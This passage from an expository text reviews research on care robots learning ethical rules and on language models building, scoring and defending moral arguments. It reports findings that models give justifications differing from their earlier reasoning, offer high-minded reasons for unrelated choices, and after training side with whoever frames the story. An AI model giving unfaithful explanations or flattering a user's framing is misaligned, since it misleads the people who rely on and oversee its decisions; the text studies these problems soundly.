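Many people find it easier to judge a case than to write a rule. GenEth learned the eldercare robot's clauses from ethicists' verdicts. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) uses verdicts to learn rules that people can read. It adapts the story of the two diabetics, making Hal a robot in a care home. Carla, a resident, asks Hal to take insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal consults its human teacher, Robin, who asks whether Dave is diabetic too.

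Hal learns from six cases. Taking the insulin is acceptable in the three where the robot knows that the person with the insulin is not diabetic, and unethical in the three where it doesn't know this. For each unethical case, the learning program writes the most specific rule its vocabulary allows, then replaces the names with variables. It then looks for a simple rule that fits all six verdicts, and finds that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic.

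This is a sensible default, because Hal refuses when in doubt and can change its verdict when it gets more information. But the rule does not depend on whether Dave agrees, how urgently Carla needs the insulin, or who owns it, so it would allow Hal to take insulin from a non-diabetic resident without asking. The program could not have learned a better rule from Robin's verdicts, because diabetes was the only medical or moral fact the researchers let it use.

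In the second example, Hal learns not to help people go out if they have COVID-19. Another resident, Sara, then asks for help getting to the gym. She has no symptoms but tested positive two days earlier, so Hal refuses and explains why. The learned rule applies to people who are positive now, but it doesn't specify how long a test result remains valid, and that may be the point Sara wants to dispute.

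A single teacher takes fewer resources than a panel, but the robot learns only one person's judgement. The residents have no say in the verdicts, and the program records what Robin decided but not why. Dyoub and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and name the shortage of examples as a major challenge.

### Letting a language model write the graph

Language models could ease that shortage. Suppose the woman refuses her blood pressure tablet and says, "Not another of those, I was dizzy all Sunday." A language model could suggest that she is confusing the tablet with last week's sleeping pill, even if no designer had foreseen the mix-up.

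Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, combine a language model with a weighted argument graph to judge whether a claim is true:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments.
2. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is in each argument, and its answers become the base scores.
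3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength. The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

One of their examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the opposing argument 0.70, and the claim ends with a strength of 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, it would have ended at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. To reach 0.75, it must have started at about 0.7. The model also supplied that number, without any argument for it, and the number was high enough for the system to accept the claim before considering either argument.

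This hidden starting score matters for accuracy too. With GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, the results on 500 medical claims were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the model answers true or false | 85% |
| the model states its confidence in the claim | 82% |
| two arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74% |
| two arguments, with the claim starting at the model's confidence | 83% |

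Combining the arguments with the model's own confidence raised accuracy by one percentage point over using confidence alone, and using the arguments alone was much less accurate. The arguments helped more in some other tests. For example, with Mixtral, an older open model, adding them raised accuracy from 77% to 81% on claims about common misconceptions. Newer models may write better arguments.

The design does make the verdict easier to contest. In another example, the system wrongly rejects a claim, and a user who spots a fallacy in the opposing argument can reverse the verdict by lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening a supporting argument under DF-QuAD never weakens the claim. An objection of this kind may therefore have no effect, but it can't backfire the way the complaint about the eldercare robot's warning did.

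The explanation is faithful to what happens after the arguments and scores are set, since anyone can repeat the calculation. It does not show why the model wrote those arguments, left out others, or gave one of them a score of 0.9. Asking the model would only produce another explanation that might not be faithful.

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of labour for decisions in medicine and elsewhere. A language model would suggest arguments and attacks, and a formal procedure would work out which arguments to accept. Each argument would link to the passage it came from, and the procedure would recalculate whenever a person changed the graph.

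Those links would help people catch invented facts. They would help less with moral arguments, because a passage can show that the woman wants privacy but not how much her privacy should count. Vasileiou and colleagues leave such judgements to people.

Their medical example shows that the attacks between arguments also need checking. A system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a disease and the drug treats that disease. A doctor then adds that the patient has a contraindication, and this argument attacks the claim that the drug is effective. The recommendation rightly changes, but the explanation is wrong, because a drug can be effective against a disease and still be unsafe for this patient. The contraindication should instead attack the step from the drug's effectiveness to the recommendation.

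The paper is a proposal and reports no trial. It leaves open whether checking and correcting a model's arguments would take people longer than doing the work themselves.

### Can models tell which arguments survive?

A formal procedure would be less necessary if language models could reliably do the calculation themselves. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems written in ASPIC+, the framework with undermining, undercutting and rebutting attacks. An argumentation engine checked the answers. The twelve tasks included working out which claims survive, diagnosing why a claim fails, and adding rules or premises that change the result.

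The best model in each family got this share of the problems completely right:

| Model | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3% |

The researchers did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse at diagnosing why a claim fails. It got only 57.5% of these problems completely right, although its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100. A diagnosis that is nearly right can still mislead someone who wants to contest a decision, because she may attack an argument that made no difference. The engine doesn't make such mistakes once the graph is built, which is a good reason to use it for this step.

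Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, by rewarding answers that the engine confirmed. On new problems, its rate of completely correct answers rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, but the improvement was uneven:

| Type of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| change the graph to get a given result | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| analyse arguments or put them into formal rules | 16.4% | 26.6% |

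The model became much better at making a chosen side win than at working out which side had won. That skill helps with finding objections, but a model can use it equally well to defend a bad decision, because the engine checks whether an added argument works, not whether it is true. In a separate test in ordinary language, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it, and training did not change this.

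### Rewarding good moral arguments

A model that learned to argue better about moral questions might also judge them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemma 4 4B, another small model. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A logic program confirmed that in each dilemma, as encoded, no action could fulfil both duties.

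The model argued every dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, including Kant's and utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers for each. It then compared its own answers in pairs, and training reinforced the ones it preferred. The researchers tested it before and after on other dilemmas, requests for advice, and fables:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
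| gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgement did not improve, and it became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing. If the daughter wanted to overrule her mother, a care robot with these traits might firmly support whichever of them asked it for advice.

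The study trained each version once and used only one small model, so larger models may respond differently. Two variations of the training also made verdicts more consistent without improving judgement, probably because the logic program could confirm that two duties conflicted but could not represent one as weightier than the other. Training therefore rewarded resolutions based only on the model's preferences among arguments.

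The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of language that changed during training. Freedman and colleagues also let a model score its own arguments, so some of those scores may reflect confident wording. Having a different model or a person set the scores would reduce the risk of a model favouring its own style.

### Reasoning or rhetoric?

A model can also give reasons that do not fit its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Other language models sorted the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults.

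Most models' choices broadly matched their reasons. But some models, especially GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 80B, gave high-minded reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages. The researchers suspect that models learn to sound morally mature without reasoning that way.

The evidence for this is weak. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts, so a choice probably has no stage of its own. Models may also appeal to principles more often than most adults because they learned from books and essays. The mismatches between models' arguments and their choices are still a reason to check whether an argument supports the recommended action, and a formal graph makes that check easier.

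Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, got more encouraging results by cross-examining models. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no obvious answer. For each verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument and asked the critical questions that go with it, which resemble those in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged the replies, and people settled disagreements about whether a defence had failed.

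| Model | Defences that failed on at least one criterion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% |

Most models could therefore defend their verdicts when questioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6's high failure rate may not be a bad sign. It mostly failed for giving insufficient grounds, and across all the models, low-scoring answers contained more words like "might" and more expressions of doubt. Only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring does not distinguish justified concessions from evasion. A model that narrows its claim after a good objection is doing what defeasible reasoning requires, and a robot that never narrowed its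 claims would score well but be hard to contest.

The study also compared the reasoning models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. The type of argument changed in at least 20% of cases for every model whose reasoning the researchers could read. Justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the earlier reasoning. A graph built from the justification could therefore contain a good argument that played little part in the decision. Even the earlier reasoning is uncertain evidence, because the researchers had only summaries of it for Claude and Gemini, and GPT-5.4's was encrypted.

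Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the failure rates may be out of date. But even if a newer model defended its verdict better, that would not show that the argument had caused the verdict.

### Who do the models leave out?

Language models can overlook people, just as panels and teachers do. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave four models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast) 100 everyday dilemmas and told them to think step by step. Depending on the model, 15–31% of the answers mentioned at most one affected party, and 50–72% expressed no uncertainty.

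A different prompt asked for a short story that named the people affected, followed the consequences of each option for two steps, and stated what remained unknown before reaching a decision. The share of answers that named at most one affected party fell to about 1% or less, and the share that mentioned no uncertainty fell to between 1% and 24%. The answers were also five to seven times longer, which may explain the improvement in the two Claude models.

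With such a prompt, a model might well have identified the people in the frailty robot's waiting room, but it would not have consulted them. In one answer, about a manager whose colleague falls ill, the model named the colleague Maya and added a business sponsor and customers. In another experiment, three copies of a model played the parties to a dispute, and 95% of the discussions in one set of tests ended in full agreement, but only between the copies.

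Language models are therefore more useful for suggesting objections than for settling them. Before the care robot calls the nurse, a model could list reasons the call might be a mistake: the doctor may have cancelled the tablet, the woman may have taken it already, or she may have meant a different pill. The robot can check her record for the first, count the tablets for the second, and ask her about the third. Only the answers would enter the graph as facts, so a bad suggestion would do little more than prompt an unnecessary question. If the model also decided how much weight to give her privacy, nobody could use her record or a tablet count to correct that weight.
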